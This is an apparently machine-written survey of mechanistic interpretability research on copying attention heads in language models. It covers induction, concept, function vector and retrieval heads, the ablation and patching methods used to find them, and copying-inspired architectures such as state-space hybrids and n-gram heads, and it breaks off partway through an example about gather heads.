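# Putting identified attention heads to use: whether findings about copying circuits help to design, prompt and control language models

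## Attention heads, copying circuits and the test of an actionable finding

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Nearly all current ones are transformers, an architecture that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). A good deal of prediction is copying, such as repeating a surname from the top of a letter, a variable from earlier in a program, or a sentence the user wants quoted. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks, have traced some of this copying to attention heads, components small enough to switch off one at a time. To judge whether anyone can do something useful with that knowledge, we need to know roughly how the heads work and what counts as "useful".

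### From tokens to attention heads

Software first splits the text into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands. A common word is usually one token, and a rare word is usually several. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of the bird name "waxwing", which splits into three tokens, w|ax|wing.

The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (512 of them in the original transformer, several thousand in larger models), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward part, which works on each position alone. Each part computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) named this running sum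 the residual stream. They described it as a communication channel because it does no processing itself, and whatever one layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them deletes it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and then converts the logits into probabilities.

The attention part of a layer consists of several heads running in parallel. At each position a head multiplies the residual stream by three learned matrices and gets three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. It then takes the dot product of the current position's query with the key at every position so far, which gives a high score where the two vectors point the same way. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides each by their total, so that they become positive weights adding up to one.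 The head's result is the sum of the values under those weights. With the queries, keys and values of all positions stacked into matrices Q, K and V, this is the formula of Vaswani and colleagues:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

Here d is the length of the query and key vectors, 64 in the original model. The division compensates for dot products growing with vector length. If the components are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the product has variance d. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores push the softmax into a region where gradients are close to zero, which would slow learning. A mask sets the scores of later positions to minus infinity, so that no position receives information from text the model has yet to predict.

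An attention head can put nearly all its weight on a single earlier token, as copying requires. If ten positions are visible, and one scores 6 after scaling while the other nine score 0, the high-scoring position gets e⁶/(e⁶ + 9) of the weight, or about 98 per cent.

In the original description, the model joins the results of all heads end to end and multiplies them by one output matrix. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that giving each head its own output matrix and adding the results is mathematically equivalent. One can therefore remove, rescale or replace a single head's contribution and leave the rest of its layer alone.

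An attention head does two separable things. Its query and key matrices determine the attention weights, and so which positions the head reads from. Its value and output matrices determine what it carries over from those positions and how that changes the prediction. Elhage and colleagues call these the QK circuit and the OV circuit, and they justify the split with a thought experiment in which one runs the model once to record every attention pattern, then runs it again with those patterns frozen. In a model made only of attention layers, the logits on the second run are a linear function of the tokens, so one can study what the heads carry separately from where they attend. A head copies if its OV circuit raises the logit of whatever token it attends to. By a rough test based on eigenvalues, 10 of the 12 heads in one of their one-layer models did so to a significant degree.

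### Copying "waxwing" in two steps

In the text w|ax|wing … w, the model has to predict what follows the last "w". It would help to attend to the earlier "ax" and raise its probability as the next token. A one-layer model can't do this directly, because its heads score an earlier position using only the current token and the token at that position, and the token "ax" carries no record of the "w" before it. The model can only use general statistics about which tokens tend to follow "w".

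A second layer removes the obstacle:

1. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from every position to the one just before it. At "ax" it reads "w" and adds to the residual stream a mark that amounts to "follows w". At "wing" it adds "follows ax".
2. In the later layer, the induction head builds its query at the last "w" from the current token, and builds its keys from those marks. The query for "w" matches the key at "ax", so nearly all the attention goes there. The OV circuit then copies the token at that position, and the logit of "ax" rises.

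If the model now outputs "ax", the same two steps run again from "ax", find the mark at "wing" and promote "wing".

The circuit works, according to Elhage and colleagues, because the induction head's keys come from tokens shifted back by one. They call the link between the heads K-composition, because the later head's key matrix reads what the earlier head wrote. The circuit stores no table of which token follows which, so it also works on gibberish, which they confirmed with random tokens repeated three times. If the current token has not occurred earlier, the induction head attends to the first token of the text and does nothing. There is evidence that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, contains a variant in which the first head passes along the position of the earlier "w" and the induction head moves that position forward by one.

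Heads of this type are called token induction heads. Among related types, concept induction heads copy the meaning of a whole word, function vector heads encode which task a prompt's examples demonstrate, and retrieval heads attend to the passage of a long text that the model is reproducing.

### How the circuit came to light

Elhage and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, published the circuit in December 2021. They limited their transformers to at most two layers, with no feed-forward parts, so that they could multiply out the weights and read off what the heads did. Three months later, in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) put forward the much bolder hypothesis that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. In-context learning means getting better at a task from information in the prompt, with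 no change to the weights. They measured it as the drop in prediction error between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. Because nobody could read the weights of a large model as they had those of the small ones, they defined an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated random sequence. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence (prefix matching) and raise that token's logit (copying).

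The evidence came from 34 models and more than 50,000 ablations. Induction heads appeared abruptly early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. Over the same period, the in-context learning score rose from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4. (A nat is a unit of log-probability. A gain of 0.4 nats makes the right token about one and a half times as probable.) One-layer models showed neither change.

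Because a coincidence in time proves little, Olsson and colleagues also altered the architecture. They replaced each key k_j with a mixture σ(α)k_j + (1 − σ(α))k_{j−1}, where α is a number the model learns. This let a single layer match on the preceding token without a previous-token head. With this change, one-layer models acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it sooner. Disabling induction heads in small attention-only models removed almost all in-context learning. In a model with 13 billion parameters, they found a head that passed the literal copying test and also helped to translate between English, French and German.

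This account is best read as history. Olsson and colleagues rated their evidence as strong and causal for small attention-only models but correlational for large ones, on which they had run no ablations. Later work has gradually weakened the claim about large models. Feucht and colleagues, for instance, argue that concept induction heads may have the broader role in in-context learning.

### Disabling, patching and steering

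Ablation means disabling a head to see what the model loses. Zero ablation replaces the head's output with zeros, while mean ablation replaces it with its average over many texts. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) explains that using the average lowers the risk of feeding later layers activations that never occur in normal use.

Activation patching saves a component's output from a run on one input and inserts it into a run on another. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe inserting activations from "The Louvre is in" into a run on "The Colosseum is in". If the prediction moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", the component carries information about the landmark. Inserting intact activations into a corrupted run tests whether they are enough to restore a behaviour, while the reverse tests whether the behaviour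 needs them.

Steering means altering a model's activations while it runs, to change its behaviour. The usual method replaces an activation h with h + αw, where w is a fixed direction and α sets the strength. To find w, researchers can subtract the average activation on texts without a concept from the average on texts with it. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares this method with others. Researchers can also steer by rescaling the output of chosen heads.

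A weak ablation result is poor evidence that a head does nothing, because other heads may do the same job. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, trained a two-layer transformer on a small image-labelling task that it could solve only by copying a label from the context. Several induction heads formed, and three previous-token heads fed them with no fixed pairing. Removing the strongest induction head lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point, but the model still reached about 98 per cent when that head was the only one left on in its layer. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a related effect in language models, where backup heads become active when a main head fails. In one study, these backup heads made up for about 70 per cent of the lost effect.

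### When a finding counts as actionable

Showing that a head causes copying is not yet showing that the knowledge helps anybody. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, call interpretability work actionable if its insights guide decisions that serve some other goal, such as performance or safety, and that people would not otherwise have taken. They do not ask this of all research, and they defend exploratory work. But where someone does claim a practical benefit, their criteria translate into a fairly strict test for attention heads. An intervention passes if:

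- researchers identified the heads first and built the intervention on that knowledge;
- it does better than the same intervention on an equal number of randomly chosen heads;
- it does better than the best method that needs no knowledge of heads;
- it does not damage the model's other abilities.

It matters whether a finding came before the method it is said to have inspired, because people can find a mechanistic explanation afterwards for almost any method that works. If an engineer finds a helpful change by trial and error, and somebody later notices that it acts on induction heads, the knowledge of heads contributed nothing. Orgad and colleagues write that induction heads directly influenced the design of Mamba, an alternative architecture to the transformer, which would make it a case where the finding came first. Researchers can also overstate an effect if they pick the heads with the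 largest effect on a set of examples and then report the effect on those same examples. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) guards against this by ranking a model's 144 heads on one set of examples and measuring them again on another. The two rankings agreed almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.974.

The random-head control is needed because disabling any heads tends to do some harm. In the same experiment, the top five heads had a mean effect of 0.412 nats on a copying task, against 0.029 for random heads, and none of 1,000 random draws matched them. Four of the five sat in the first two layers, where heads might be more important in general, but random heads drawn from the same layers still had a mean effect of only 0.051 nats. *Thought Anchors* (2025) takes the same precaution in a study of reasoning. The heads of interest there cluster in late layers,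 so the control disabled an equal number of other heads in each affected layer. Without such matching, researchers may attribute the importance of a layer to the particular heads they disabled.

A control of random heads still leaves out the alternative a practitioner would consider, which is to ask for the desired behaviour in the prompt. Wu and colleagues compared steering with prompting on two of Google's Gemma 2 models, using 500 concepts for each layer they tested. Prompting beat every other method, and fine-tuning (further training of the weights) came second. Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) found similar results on three models in *RealControlBench*. Prompting did better than all the steering methods at following instructions and at carrying a task through its next turn.

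The ranking is open to dispute. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, revisited the sparse autoencoders that had done badly in the comparison by Wu and colleagues. These networks break activations down into many separate features. When a supervised procedure chose the features, the autoencoders performed almost as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains few parameters. So part of the original gap came from how the features were chosen, and a fair comparison has to put similar effort into each method. These benchmarks settle nothing about copying heads in particular, but they show the performance that a method based on those heads would have to match. The right comparison also depends on the task. A method that saves memory has to beat other ways of compressing memory, not prompting.

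It is easy to steer a model into mentioning a topic if damage to its sentences is ignored. Wu and colleagues therefore rate each steered answer from 0 to 2 on presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction, and fluency, then take the harmonic mean. An answer rated 2, 2 and 0 scores 0 overall, compared with 1.33 under an ordinary average. Steering can also do harm that appears only later in a task. On the model Qwen3-8B, Cai and colleagues found one steering method slightly better than prompting at deciding whether to use a tool, ask for clarification or decline (42.0 against 40.5 per cent), but much worse on success in the follow-up (16.25 against 24.5).

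The five heads that did so well against random controls were not shown to be specific to copying. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* compares how much disabling them affects copying and arithmetic. The difference is only 0.139 nats, within the range that random heads produced (up to 0.163 at the 95th percentile). By subtraction, the effect on arithmetic was about 0.27 nats. The heads matter for copying, but using them to control it would also interfere with arithmetic.

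## What disabling and patching heads shows about copying

*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* reports that the gap between copying and arithmetic for those five GPT-2 heads shrank from 0.139 to 0.056 nats in a larger rerun with 500 examples. Evidence of specificity would be better if disabling one group of heads ruined one kind of copying but spared another, and disabling a second group did the reverse, because the heads' general importance could not explain that pattern. Feucht and colleagues found roughly this pattern in token induction heads and concept induction heads (token heads and concept heads for short).

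### Two copying scores

Feucht and colleagues find both groups by activation patching. For the concept copying score, they write a line of random tokens that ends in a word or name of several tokens, such as w|ax|wing, and then start the same line again. In a corrupted version of the prompt they replace the first line with other tokens, so that the model has nothing to copy. They take one head's output from the clean run, at the last random token before "waxwing" is due for the second time, and insert it at the same place in the corrupted run. The prompt goes on to supply "w", and they measure how much more probable "ax" has become:

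ConceptCopying(head) = average over words c of [P(c₂ | head's clean output inserted) − P(c₂ | corrupted prompt)]

Here c₂ is the second token of the word. The next token after the point where the output is inserted is c₁, so a head that copies single tokens should make only c₁ more probable. If c₂ also becomes more probable one step later, the head has probably copied the whole word.

The token copying score puts random tokens r in place of the word, and measures the token that comes immediately next:

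TokenCopying(head) = average over random sequences r of [P(r₁ | head's clean output inserted) − P(r₁ | corrupted prompt)]

Feucht and colleagues calculated the scores for every head in four open models (Llama-2-7b, Llama-3-8b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b), using 1,024 names and other phrases as concepts. Few heads rank near the top for both concept copying and token copying. Concept heads cluster in the early-middle layers, whereas token heads are more scattered and more often late. The concept heads do not seem to copy just any two tokens in a row. When the researchers measured the second token of random sequences, the largest effect of any head was at most a third as large as for real words.

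The attention patterns fit this reading. Llama-2-7b splits "windowpane" into window|p|ane. When it is about to repeat the word, its token heads attend to "window" and its concept heads attend to "ane", the last token, where models tend to store the meaning of the whole word. The division isn't perfect, since the head with the third-highest token copying score also attends to "ane".

### Translating without copying, and copying without translating

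To see what the model needs each group of heads for, Feucht and colleagues gave it vocabulary lists. A prompt lists ten words in, say, Spanish, followed by their English translations in the same order, and the model has to continue the second list. In other versions, the model has to give synonyms, antonyms or capitalised forms of the words, or exactly copy a list of English words or nonsense tokens. Each task had 1,024 prompts. They then used mean ablation to disable the top heads in each ranking.

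In Llama-2-7b, disabling concept heads lowered accuracy on translation, synonyms and antonyms but had no effect on exact copying. Disabling token heads ruined the model's copying of nonsense, but it could still do the other tasks. Disabling either group left English copying intact, as expected if each group can do it alone. Llama-3-8b and OLMo-2-7b behaved similarly, but the results for token heads were less clear in Pythia-6.9b. The separation also weakened when every word was a single token, so token heads may help with meaning when a word and its token coincide.

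Comparing damage across tasks is hard because the result can depend on how the damage to each task is scaled. Saldaña Ulloa (2026) abandoned a similar comparison between comprehension and production in *Reading Without a Reader* for this reason. The result for Llama-2-7b is fairly safe from this objection, since each ablation left some tasks almost unaffected, and damage that slight would be small on any scale.

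Feucht and colleagues disabled the 32 of Llama-2-7b's 1,024 heads with the highest token copying scores, then asked the model to repeat a literary sentence. The intact model reproduced the sentence exactly. With the heads disabled, it dropped "not without pleasure" and turned "in many cases have caught myself" into "I have caught myself many times". Llama-3-8b, under the same treatment, rewrote a short Python loop as a list comprehension. The researchers compare this to deep dyslexia, a reading disorder in which a patient may read CANARY aloud as "parrot". They chose 32 heads because disabling that many shows the effect without stopping the copying altogether, so the examples illustrate the two routes but don't measure how often a model paraphrases.

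The patching results agree with the ablation results. Moving the outputs of concept heads from one translation prompt to another changes which word the model translates, but not the language it answers in. The language depends on function vector heads, which encode the task. In both Llama models, the head with the highest concept copying score also has the highest function vector score, so these categories overlap too.

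### Function vector heads and few-shot accuracy

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested this against the rival explanation that function vector heads drive it, using 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

Their induction score measures prefix matching only. For 50 random tokens r₁ … r₅₀ and their repetition r′₁ … r′₅₀, it is the sum of the attention that a head pays from each repeated token to the one it should copy:

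S_I = Σᵢ attention(r′ᵢ → rᵢ₊₁)

They average this over 1,000 sequences and rescale it to lie between 0 and 1.

The function vector score measures an effect on the answer, by a method that Todd and colleagues published in 2024. Take a prompt with ten example pairs, such as words and their antonyms, followed by a new word. Yin and Steinhardt first average a head's output over many prompts for that task, and call the average ā. Then they shuffle the answers among the examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrates the task. Finally they run the model on the shuffled prompt p̃, replace the head's output with ā, and see how far the model's output for the correct answer y recovers:

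S_FV = f(p̃ | head output := ā)[y] − f(p̃)[y]

A head scores highly if its average output can stand in for the lost examples.

Yin and Steinhardt compared the top 2 per cent of heads by induction score with the top 2 per cent by function vector score. The two sets shared no heads in seven of the 12 models and overlapped by 5 to 15 per cent in the others. But in most models a typical function vector head still ranks around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and vice versa. Disabling a large batch of induction heads will therefore also disable some function vector heads, and researchers may attribute the effect to the wrong mechanism.

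Their remedy was ablation "with exclusion", which disabled induction heads but spared any in the top 2 per cent for function vectors, and vice versa. They scored heads on 26 tasks and measured few-shot accuracy on 19 others. Without exclusion, disabling induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy more than disabling random heads did. With exclusion, in models above a billion parameters, it reduced accuracy about as little as disabling random heads. Disabling function vector heads still reduced accuracy severely, and the difference between the effects of disabling the two kinds of head grew with model size. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, disabling either kind had a similar effect.

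Earlier work reached a different conclusion partly because it used small models and because the two kinds of head overlap, but Yin and Steinhardt attribute most of the difference to the metric. When they replaced few-shot accuracy with the measure used by Olsson and colleagues, the drop in loss between the 50th and the 500th token, the result reversed in models above 345 million parameters. Induction heads then mattered more than function vector heads, though by less as models grew. The two measures depend on different skills. By the 500th token of a document, many names and phrases have already occurred, so a head that promotes whatever followed them last time will lower the loss. In an antonym task, the prompt usually contains no earlier copy of the answer, so the model has to infer the task and apply it to a new word.

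*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found the same split in three newer models, and its results by position in the text support this explanation. The harm from disabling function vector heads appears early and then levels off, while the harm from disabling induction heads keeps growing as the text gets longer. One of the models gained layers during training and another runs some layers repeatedly. Both relied more on induction heads than the third, ordinary model did, even for few-shot tasks.

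Large models still need induction heads for at least some tasks. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) used synthetic token sequences that a model can learn only from the prompt. Disabling all induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance performance and severely damaged the performance of one with 3 billion. Disabling the same number of other heads, chosen at random, had little effect. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) studied three Pythia models and found that some function vector heads work against the correct answer when the heads are selected by how strongly they react to the labels in the examples. Strengthening all the selected heads could therefore also strengthen those that work against the correct answer.

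Yin and Steinhardt also followed seven Pythia models through training. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function vector heads began with high induction scores, which fell as their function vector scores rose. They saw no heads change in the other direction. They speculate that induction is a stepping stone to the more abstract function vector mechanism. Disabling heads in a finished model can't test this, because a head that is dispensable at the end of training may have been necessary earlier.

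### Retrieval heads in long documents

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for the heads that copy from far back in a long input. They hid one sentence, the "needle", in an unrelated text of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and asked a question that only this sentence answers. They credit a head with copying a token if the model generates a token of the needle while the head's strongest attention falls on that same token in the needle. If k is the set of tokens in the needle and g is the set that the head copies in this way, then:

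Retrieval score = |g ∩ k| / |k|

A head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged each head's score over about 600 tests per model and called any head above 0.1 a retrieval head. In models from four families, 3 to 6 per cent of heads passed this threshold, while 45 to 73 per cent scored zero. The ranking stayed largely intact after long-context training and chat training, with a correlation above 0.8 between the scores of a base model and those of its descendants. Some heads pass the threshold by copying a few tokens in many contexts, because the set of active heads changes as the model writes its answer.

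Like the induction score, this score measures attention, and a head can attend to a token without affecting the output. To get causal evidence, Wu and colleagues disabled the heads and tested the models on needles they had not used for scoring. With the top 50 retrieval heads disabled, about 5 per cent of the total, every model scored below 50 on the needle test. Disabling 50 random heads lowered scores much less. The model gave part of the answer when only the strongest heads were disabled, and made something up when more were. For example, one needle was a recommendation to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park in San Francisco, and the model with disabled heads recommended the beach instead, in fluent English.

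The effect carried over to realistic tasks. On questions about recent news articles, disabling retrieval heads in Mistral-7B-Instruct cut the F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, by up to 23.1 per cent. It also lowered performance on mathematics and general-knowledge questions when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, but hardly at all when the prompt asked for the answer alone. A model that reasons in steps has to keep referring back to the question and to its own earlier lines.

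### Two routes to a pronoun

Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, tested the two copying routes on a task that was not designed around them. One sentence refers to a technician as "he", another refers to a customer as "she", and the model must choose a pronoun for the technician. It could retrieve the technician and the pronoun as a unit or repeat the most recent pronoun. Trinley and colleagues equate the first with concept copying and the second with token copying. They ranked heads by patching between prompts that present the two people in different orders, using 50 examples for each route, and then disabled the top heads on 50 new examples. The table gives accuracy before and after disabling these heads, and the change in accuracy from disabling the same number of random heads.

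| Model | Concept heads disabled | Accuracy | Random heads | Token heads disabled | Accuracy | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 | 1.00 → 0.96 | −0.04 | 21 | 0.48 → 0.76 | −0.04 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 11 | 0.94 → 0.16 | −0.07 | 72 | 0.80 → 0.44 | −0.22 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 11 | 0.80 → 0.16 | 0.00 | 41 | 0.34 → 0.08 | −0.01 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 16 | 0.98 → 0.70 | 0.00 | 61 | 0.68 → 0.64 | 0.00 |
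| Gemma-2-9B | 23 | 0.98 → 0.86 | −0.02 | 49 | 0.80 → 0.64 | −0.03 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29 | 0.88 → 0.30 | −0.07 | 1 | 0.46 → 0.90 | −0.05 |

In five of the six models, disabling a fairly small set of concept heads did far more damage than disabling random heads. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B, where disabling either set caused a loss of 0.04. Trinley and colleagues suggest that this model spreads the concept route over many heads. Another possible explanation is that the model began at 100 per cent, where its confidence can fall a good deal before any answer changes. A measure based on log-probabilities would distinguish the two explanations.

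The token route was more diffuse. Disabling 72 heads lowered OLMo-2-1B's accuracy by 0.36, but disabling random heads instead lowered it by 0.22. Accuracy rose in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and in Qwen disabling a single head was enough to raise it. (The paper reports a gain of 0.40 for Llama, but the accuracies it lists differ by 0.28.) Trinley and colleagues conclude that the two routes compete, and that without the token heads these models stop favouring the most recent pronoun.

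The gain in Qwen is the closest any of these experiments comes to an improvement, and it is an unusual result for this method. Disabling a head can show that the model needs it in a particular setting, and patching shows no more than that. The target in a copying score is what the intact model already does with an intact prompt, so even a perfect score is no evidence that strengthening the head would improve a working model. Testing that requires changing the head and checking the result against the criteria for an actionable finding. The Qwen gain, which comes from 50 template sentences and a choice among a few pronouns, is a good reason to run that experiment but can't replace it.

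### What the same heads do elsewhere

All these studies name a head after the test that picked it out. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) warn that a head's behaviour on a narrow task rarely matches its behaviour in general. They present *HeadVis*, a tool from Anthropic for browsing what a head does across ordinary text. One early head in the model Claude Haiku 3.5 was already known to track the width of lines. It also links the two halves of years such as 1|776, and the pieces of long words such as interpret|ability. Disabling it to study line breaks would also interfere with how the model links the parts of years and long words.

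Their example of a "fuzzy" induction head, from the same model, clarifies what copying means. In a rhyming poem, the head attends from "gleam" back to the line break after "dream". The word "gleam" has not occurred before, so an ordinary induction head would find no match. Luger and colleagues broke the attention score down into pairs of features, directions in the activations that represent recognisable properties. The main pair matched an "ea" sound at the end of a line with a line break that follows an "ee" sound. The head then copied the line break. Only the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends, was fuzzy, while the OV circuit copied as literally as it does in any token induction head. Other heads of this type match words across languages, or "aunt" with "uncle".

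Feucht and colleagues' concept heads are loose in another way, since they carry over a meaning that the model can express in several languages. Somebody who wants to change how a model copies therefore has to know whether to change the half of the head that determines where it attends or the half that determines what it copies. Ablation can't show which, because it removes the whole head.

### Compensation by other heads

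Backup heads can hide the effect of an ablation. The best-known example uses a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to somebody. GPT-2 small should answer "Mary", and three heads do much of the copying of that name to the output. In the intact model, "Mary" leads "John" by 2.57 logits. Disabling all three heads reduces the lead by only 0.28. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) explains that this is because eight backup heads take over. Disabling the three heads together with the backups does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

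Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup can get the same value as an irrelevant head on any score that measures heads one by one in the intact model. They therefore disable the main heads first, then look for heads whose importance has grown. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this method scored 0.941 at identifying the eight known backups, against 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. It requires already knowing the main heads.

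Some compensation comes from spare heads taking over, and some comes from heads that normally suppress the tokens earlier heads copy. When the copying stops, so does the suppression. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributed 39 per cent of the compensation in the Mary and John task to two such heads. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) found that other heads counteract retrieval heads in the same way. In GPT-2 XL they lower the correct answer's lead by 0.41 logits, and disabling the ten strongest retrieval heads removes 0.32 logits of that reduction. That is about 7 per cent of the intact lead, so it could distort the measurement of a small effect but would not hide a large one.

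Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, go further and argue that compensation in general is the release of opposition that was already there. On a true-or-false task in four models, they gradually weakened one or two key neurons and found that downstream components mostly responded in proportion, with no threshold at which a backup switched on. In the Mary and John circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same rule. If they are right, zero ablation and mean ablation are different doses, and the data determine the dose for each example. Two studies that disable the same head by different methods might then reasonably reach different conclusions about its importance. But most of their evidence comes from a single task with a one-word answer, and it is early to extend their argument to copying long passages.

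A programming mistake can distort the result even more. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* describes code that zeroed a slice of the attention layer's output after the output matrix had mixed the heads. The effects measured with this code had almost no correlation with those of a correct ablation (0.057), and the two lists of the five most important heads had no head in common.

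Redundancy matters most to anyone who wants to switch copying off. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026) disabled the five known induction heads of GPT-2 small and removed 60.8 per cent of its ability to repeat random tokens. To remove 94.7 per cent, Wang had to disable a community of 30 heads, a fifth of the model's total, most of which have almost no effect when disabled alone. Disabling random sets of 30 heads from the same layers removed 1.9 per cent. Wang also tried deleting two directions from the residual stream that many heads share. In GPT-2 small this removed 92.3 per cent of the copying, but it also raised the loss on ordinary text by 1.6 nats, which makes the right token about five times less probable. In Pythia-6.9b the loss rose by 8.6 nats, which left the model useless.

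## Architectures designed around copying heads

An attention head can copy a word from any distance because the model stores the keys and values of all past tokens. This key-value cache grows with the text, and so does the work of searching it. Recurrent models avoid the cost by keeping a state of fixed size, which they update after every token. State-space models (SSMs), of which Mamba is the best known, are a recent family of them. One SSM layer computes:

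h_t = A_t h_{t−1} + B_t x_t

y_t = C_t h_t + D_t x_t

Here x_t is the input at position t, h_t is the state, y_t is the output, and the model learns the four matrices or computes them from the input. The model can repeat a phone number from several paragraphs back only if the state still holds the number after every update since. Designers who know which heads copy in a transformer can try to supply just that ability and leave out most of the attention.

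### Why a fixed state copies poorly

A passage of m tokens from a vocabulary of V tokens has Vᵐ possible versions. A state that distinguishes them all needs at least m log₂ V bits, so it has to grow with the passage. Cooper, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2026), in *Expressivity-Efficiency Tradeoffs for Hybrid Sequence Models*, prove a more general bound for tasks that involve looking something up in a long text. Stacking recurrent layers doesn't help, because the stack is equivalent to a single layer with the combined state. In transformers that save memory by attending only to a sliding window, the windows of all the layers must add up to at least the distance back to the information the model needs.

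A hybrid of recurrent and attention layers can avoid the limits of each. For a task called selective copying, Cooper and colleagues construct a recurrent layer that tracks the most recent number in the text and an attention layer that looks back that many positions and copies the token there. Hybrids that learned the task from data matched or outperformed pure models with six times as many parameters.

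### Recall tasks as a guide to design

Researchers were using small copying tasks to compare architectures well before anyone built a model around particular heads. In associative recall, the input lists pairs such as A 3, B 7, C 1 and then repeats a key. If the key is B, the model must answer 7. A token induction head does this. Fu and colleagues studied the task in 2023 alongside their H3 model, which combines a convolution-like layer with linear attention. Linear attention is a form of attention that adds up keys and values in a table of fixed size. Mamba belongs to the same line of work, and Orgad and colleagues trace its design to induction heads.

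This task was a good choice because associative recall accounts for most of the difference in performance between attention and one family of convolutional models, according to a finding by Simran Arora and colleagues that Bick, Xing and Gu (2025) cite in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*. But a recall task makes only modest use of interpretability, because it tests for the behaviour of induction heads without requiring anyone to locate a head in a trained model.

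Passing the test also does not guarantee that a model will match transformers on harder in-context tasks. *In-Context Language Learning* (Akyürek, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gave models strings from an artificial language, generated by a random finite automaton, and asked them to produce more strings from that language. Each problem used a new language, so the models had to learn it from the prompt. Transformers did much better than recurrent and convolutional models, including some that had matched them on simpler in-context tasks.

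### Hard-wired n-gram heads

Akyürek and colleagues found that the successful transformers had developed n-gram heads, which work like token induction heads but match several recent tokens instead of one. Suppose a text contains "Anna Berg sings", later "Peter Berg paints", and then "Anna Berg" again, with one token per word. A token induction head matches only "Berg", so it finds both "sings" and "paints", while a head that matches the last two tokens finds only "sings".

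They then built such heads into other models by fixing the matching rule in advance. The hard-wired head gives equal weight to every position that follows an earlier occurrence of the last n tokens, and the model learns only how to use what the head brings back. Because the rule needs nothing but the token sequence, it works in recurrent and convolutional models as well as in transformers. All these types improved on the artificial languages and on ordinary text. In models with 340 million parameters, perplexity fell by up to 1.14 points, or 6.7 per cent. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so this is a gain of about 0.07 nats per token.)

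The finding came before the method here, as required. It is less clear how much of the gain would remain in larger models, because a transformer with more capacity and training data may form equally good heads by itself.

The hard-wired rule is also cruder than what transformers learn. D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, show how a two-layer transformer can match the last k tokens. In the first layer, k heads each copy one of the k preceding tokens to the current position. In the second layer, a single head compares the current context with every earlier one and gives position s a weight proportional to:

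exp(Σ β_r), summed over the places r where the two contexts agree

The numbers β_r set how much each agreement counts. With both set to 2 in the example above, "sings" gets a weight of e⁴ ≈ 55 for two matching tokens, and "paints" gets e² ≈ 7 for one. Ignoring all other words, the head puts 88 per cent on "sings". With both set to 5, it puts over 99 per cent there, which is close to exact matching. The softer version helps when the full context is too rare to have occurred before. A single hard-wired head ignores partial matches, although adding heads with a smaller n would recover some of them. D'Angelo and colleagues found the attention patterns predicted for the softer version in trained transformers.

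Building these heads in, rather than leaving the model to learn them, may matter more in reinforcement learning. A transformer doing in-context reinforcement learning improves at a new task by reading the record of its earlier actions and rewards. *N-Gram Induction Heads for In-Context RL* (2024) reports that adding n-gram heads made training less sensitive to settings such as the learning rate, and that the model needed much less data to generalise than a standard method, Algorithm Distillation. Exact matching requires discrete symbols, so the researchers converted images into codes from a fixed list. They did not test the method on continuous sensor readings or in the more demanding test environments.

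### Gather heads and aggregate heads

The alternative to building in a matching rule is to start with a trained transformer and find out how much of its attention can be removed. Bick and colleagues did preliminary work for this by asking why SSMs do badly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, when they match transformers on other tests of knowledge.

One MMLU question asks for the central node of 802.11 wireless operations and offers "B. Access Point" among four options, each on its own line. Llama-3.1-8B finds the letter in two steps:

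1. A gather head, at the line break that ends each option, attends to the tokens of that option and collects their content there.
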